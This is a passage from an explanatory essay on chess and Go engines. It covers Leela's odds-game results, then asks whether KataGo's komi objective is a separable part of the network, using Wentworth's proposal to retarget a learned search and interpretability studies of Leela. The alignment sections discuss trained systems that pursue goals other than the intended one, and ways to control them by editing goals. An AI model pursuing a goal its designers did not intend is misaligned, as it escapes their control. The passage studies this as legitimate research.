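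Training left Leela's odds network with a new fixed assumption that White is the stronger side, because White was always stronger in the training games. The network therefore can't properly judge games in which Leela gives odds as Black. The project got around this with a special version of the program that swaps the colours before each evaluation. KataGo instead uses an input to indicate which player is stronger.

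Fine-tuning changed both the starting positions and the opponent, so its success doesn't show how much each contributed. One could fine-tune another copy on odds games between two equally strong engines, then test both copies against the same human-like opponent. If they did about equally well, familiarity with the positions would explain the success.

### Results against grandmasters

Before Leela, engines usually couldn't overcome knight odds against a grandmaster. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon recalls that he blundered his extra piece back in the opening of his first game against Komodo, another leading engine. Komodo's win was the first official one by an engine over a grandmaster in a rapid game at knight odds, but Smerdon won the match convincingly. Over three such matches, Komodo Dragon had 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses, a third of the points, according to Marcogio9.

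The table shows some of Leela's results. The figures for Aleksandr Lenderman come from Marcogio9. The others come from Kaufman's forum posts, including *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, on the three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess.

| Opponent | Leela plays without | Time per player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
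| Unnamed Israeli grandmaster, 2024 | Knight | 20 minutes + 5 seconds | 5.5–4.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, by mid-2025 | Knight | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 9.5–4.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura, by mid-2025 | Queen | Bullet (the fastest games) | Drawn |

Leela scored 15 points out of 18 against Lenderman, far above the third of the points that Komodo scored, although the opponents and conditions differed and Lenderman's match was unofficial. Nakamura's knight-odds score also needs some caution. He had planned three games, lost the second and third, and then kept playing for a second win, which he never got. He also talked to his audience throughout. At rook odds he had White, which Leela Chess Zero values at about 100 Elo, in eight of the 14 games, yet he won only two. Kaufman says better hardware helped the program in that match.

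Fast games favour the engine because people make more mistakes when short of time. A stricter test in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 gave 19 strong players 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, mostly at rook odds. The organisers gathered the players in one club to rule out cheating and paid prize money for wins and draws so they would take the games seriously. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) concludes that a master with an extra rook is no longer certain to beat the engine at this speed, although such a win had seemed obvious for decades.

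In a 2026 blitz challenge, Leela played without its queen against opponents without a knight, a net handicap of about six pawns. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026) puts Leela's performance at about 2580 on the international blitz scale in games of three minutes plus one second a move. Only the winner, Xiong, scored at least 50% against it. In faster games, Leela performed more than 100 Elo better.

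Part of that gap may come from practice rather than thinking time, since most players tried the slower games after gaining experience in the faster ones. Xiong said his many earlier bullet games against the queen-odds programs had helped him a lot. Other participants found draws fairly easy to get. The network learned from games against an engine that imitated people but, unlike the human players, did not adapt to Leela's style between games.

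## Is the objective a separable part of the network?

KataGo's network plays well at many komi values, but this doesn't show how it stores the objective. The network might handle komi in one replaceable part, or komi might alter thousands of its learned judgements at once. This matters beyond games because one proposal for controlling AI systems requires the objective to be a part that researchers can find and replace.

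### Retargeting a learned search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed that researchers locate two things inside a trained system, its concept of what its designers want it to aim for (such as what the user intends) and its search process, and then set the concept as the search's goal. The proposal assumes that the system has such a concept and that training has produced a general search process, which can take in many different goals and return a plan for each.

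Wentworth argues that this would completely remove the major problem that a trained system may pursue a different goal from the one its designers trained it for. The designers would still have to choose the right goal. He doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

Wentworth expects the goal to be replaceable because a good search calls itself on smaller problems. To win, a Go player may need to save a group, and to save it, connect two stones. A search that handles such subgoals must be able to accept each one as an input. He would replace only the outermost goal and let the search keep choosing its own subgoals.

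The main objection comes from a commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, who uses the example of A*, a route-finding algorithm that chooses where to search next using an estimate of the remaining distance. If someone changes the destination but not the estimate, A* searches in the wrong places. The commenter expects the estimates in a powerful system to be highly specific to its goal.

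Wentworth replies that a program can generate these estimates by ignoring some of a problem's constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful estimate for any destination. He thinks such shortcuts depend much more on the environment than on the goal.

The maze example works because the formula for straight-line distance takes the destination as an input, whereas a value head trained under one win condition has no input for the goal. Another commenter makes this point by imagining that Stockfish's goal is changed to maximizing the largest number of pawns the player ever has. Everything it uses to judge whether a move helps to win would then be useless, as would its tables of solved endgames. The argument applies equally to a goal like finishing the game with as many pawns as possible, which avoids the problem that the commenter's goal is trivial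 if taken literally, since players never have more than the eight pawns they start with.

How much of an endgame table becomes useless depends on the new goal. If stalemate counts as a win, every endgame that was a win under classical rules is still a win, because the old winning strategy leads to checkmate against any defence. Only the draws need to be worked out again. In a misère game, where the usual winning condition counts as a loss, most of the table would be wrong.

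### What training would favour

The first commenter distinguishes two kinds of system. In one, other parts of the system call a search routine with different problems. The other is a search with a single fixed goal, where training doesn't favor keeping the goal separate but does favor shortcuts that only work for that goal. Wentworth has the first kind in mind. The commenter eventually accepts that kind as plausible, but still expects trained systems to be closely tuned to their training tasks, with search playing a smaller role.

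An ordinary AlphaZero network trains on tens of millions of games with a single win condition. Wentworth's argument concerns systems that face a wide variety of problems, so a chess network without a replaceable goal would be only weak evidence against it. KataGo is somewhat closer to the systems he describes, because its training games vary in komi and rules.

The goal of the tree search around the network is in the scoring code, and an engineer can replace it in minutes. As the A* objection predicts, the Hex network still lost every misère game when its search used the right scoring code with the old estimates. Whether the network itself also contains a separable objective is an open question.

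### A goal slot or a family of evaluations

Suppose a network takes the komi *k* as an input and evaluates positions well throughout its training range. It might have a goal slot. In that case, one part works out what can happen on the board, and a shared procedure uses this to find good play for whatever komi is in the slot. Or it might have learned an indexed family of evaluations, one for each komi, with the input selecting among them:

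V(s, k) = V_k(s)

Any function of *s* and *k* can be written this way, so good play within the training range can't show whether the objective is a separable part of the network. Similarly, someone who can multiply and someone who has only memorised the tables up to 12 × 12 will both answer 7 × 8 correctly, but only the first can work out 23 × 47.

SAI separates the objective by design, but only in its win rate, which a fixed formula computes from the komi and the network's α and β. The network still learns to estimate α and β from games with particular win conditions. On the 7 × 7 board, where the fair komi is 9, Morandin and colleagues had the impression, which they did not measure, that networks trained at a komi of 7.5 or 8.5 played less subtly than those trained at 9.5. If they are right, the win condition affects how much a network learns about the board as well as how it scores the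 result.

In KataGo's network, komi enters at the first layer and can influence everything after it. The simplest kind of slot would estimate Black's lead without using the komi, then subtract the komi at the end. That can't be the whole mechanism, because in the users' reports KataGo's score estimate moved by 2.8 points more than the komi did. The extra 2.8 points could come from an indexed family or from a more capable slot that works out how White would play under the new komi.

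### Observations that would tell them apart

A general procedure for handling komi should keep working at values the network never saw in training, while a learned family of objectives need not. Leela Zero's fractional komi inputs gave tolerable results in some networks and nonsense in others, but those networks had trained at only one komi, which gave little pressure to develop a separate slot for the objective. A failure by KataGo at an extreme komi would also be ambiguous, because the large input could disrupt a sound procedure and the positions would be unfamiliar. A fairer test would take an ordinary position in which Black is 60 points ahead and set the komi to about 60. The board would be familiar from one-sided games, and only its combination with the komi would be new.

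**New combinations of rules.** If a network has separate slots for the ko rule and the scoring rule, training it on all but one combination of the two should be enough for it to handle the missing one. KataGo can't be used for this test because Wu varied the rules at random and held no combination back. Success would be only moderate evidence for slots, and less informative than failure, because a family of evaluations can also interpolate to the missing combination when the effects of the two rules simply add up.

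The pass-based attack by Wang and colleagues is an accidental test of a related kind, since it put the network in unfamiliar positions under familiar rules. If the network contained a procedure that applied the scoring rule to any position, it should have avoided the losing passes, though it may have misjudged those positions for reasons unrelated to scoring.

**Edits to internal activations.** Activations are the numbers a network computes on its way from input to output. Let h(s, k) be the activations in a middle layer, and compare two komi values in the same position:

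d(s) = h(s, 3.5) − h(s, 7.5)

Let d be the change in a layer's activations when the komi input changes from 7.5 to 3.5 and the position stays the same. If the layer represents komi separately, d should be nearly the same in every position. A researcher could then average d over some positions, add the average to the activations in new positions while leaving the input at 7.5, and get the moves the network would choose at 3.5. If komi is mixed into evaluations of particular groups and territories, d will vary between positions and adding the average will work badly. The test is only useful some way into the network, because d is the same in every position until the first layer sets negative values to zero.

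Success would show that the network has a slot for komi, but not that it has one for goals in general. Wentworth's proposal also requires being able to write in a goal that the network has a concept of but has never pursued, such as being the first to capture a stone.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

Researchers have to find a search inside a network before they can redirect it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for one in Leela Chess Zero's policy network, run without the tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it keeps a separate set of activations for each square. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker one doesn't.

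For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered the best move. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, the most important square was often the one where the player's following move would land, two half-moves ahead. Replacing its activations lowered the odds of the correct move enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. On a logarithmic scale, the largest effect from any unrelated square was less than a third as big.

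Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head, a component that moves information between squares, that carried information from the square of a future move back to the square of the current move. A simple classifier trained on the network's activations predicted the future move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when trained on those of a network with random weights. This is good evidence that Leela looks ahead in some positions. But they examined only one line of play per puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several.

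Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the seventh half-move and found a weak signal there. In 609 puzzles with two roughly equal solutions, disrupting the squares of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, so the network seems to weigh alternatives.

Cruz found that the attention head Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while another head was more active when it didn't. A general search would probably use the same parts of the network whatever its goal, so this is evidence against a separable objective. The evidence is weak because checkmates also differ from other tactics in ways unrelated to the goal, such as how few replies the opponent has. Cruz leaves modified rules to future work.

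Whether any of this amounts to a search that someone could redirect depends partly on how search is defined. *Searching for Search*, a 2022 essay that predates these studies of Leela, argues that examples of search are easy to give, but that nobody has a good account of the wider class of computations that should count. Leela's look-ahead may contain no explicit goal that could be replaced. It could simply represent moves that tended to be good in training.

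### When later layers overrule the look-ahead

Even a successful change to the look-ahead might not change the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move the same Leela network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the network had the right move at an intermediate layer but output a wrong one. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, but the late layers shifted the choice toward safer moves. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate, so the network was missing wins under the objective it was trained on.

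In 97% of these puzzles, where the policy head chose a wrong move, the value head rated the position after the correct move higher. The value head had the easier task because it evaluated the positions one move later. Still, the two heads ranked the moves differently, which makes it seem less likely that a single goal governs the whole network.

Sandmann and colleagues then edited the activations. They used formulas from an old version of Stockfish to measure concepts such as king safety and the opponent's threats. For each concept, they calculated the average direction to shift a layer's activations to make the network favour it more. When they shifted layer 13 in the opposite direction for the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously failed in one set. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share of correct solutions rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

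One fixed direction, calculated from ordinary positions, changed play in many new positions. The komi test requires this sort of edit. But the edit changed the network's style of play, while the goal remained checkmate. It also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved.

### Value, checkmate and skill

Other studies break a network's activations down into features, patterns that each respond to something recognisable. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for a newer Leela network in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. In layer 14 they found one feature that is active on every square when the network predicts a win and another that is active when it predicts a loss. These features track how well the game is going rather than what counts as a win. Reversing them might reverse the network's evaluation, but, as misère Hex and Nim show, reversing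 the evaluation for the normal game doesn't produce a correct one for the misère game.

Features for checkmate threats appear as early as layer 1 and as late as layer 13. If those features are typical, the knowledge of how to win is spread through the network. Making the network treat stalemate as a win would probably require changing many of these features. *Chessformer* (2026) also reports features for forks and pins in Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves. These tactics win pieces, which would help with many goals, but not in a game where players try to lose their pieces.

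The closest analogue to a komi input is the skill setting in Maia networks, a number that specifies how strong a player to imitate. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) removed the output of one attention head at a time and measured the effect on move scores at different skill settings. Higher settings brought deeper layers into use, although the weights stayed the same. This suggests that the setting changes how the network chooses a move, which fits an indexed family better than a value read off at the end. Skill is not a goal, though, and a komi input may work differently. Running the same experiment on KataGo at two komi values would be straightforward.

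### What nobody seems to have tested

Research on Go networks has focused on board patterns. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) used comments from 10,000 annotated games to look for human concepts, such as ladders, in the activations of two policy networks. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) extracted interactions between stones from published KataGo networks.

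No published study appears to have looked for representations of komi, rules or score inside a Go network. Finding them would by itself be weak evidence of a separable objective, because KataGo receives the komi and rules as inputs and has to output a score. Causal evidence would be more useful, such as the network choosing different moves when researchers edit only its internal representation of komi.

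No study seems to have changed the win condition of a chess or Go network by editing its activations, either. Researchers have tried to redirect much simpler agents, including a network that solves mazes. In chess, Stalemate=win would be a good first target, since it leaves the legal moves unchanged. Sandmann and colleagues' method could supply a direction in the activations that favours stalemating the opponent, and the edited network could then play against the original and against a network fine-tuned for the variant. Beating the original might only mean that the edit had made the network less cautious, so the edited network should also play ordinary chess, where the same stalemates should lower its score.
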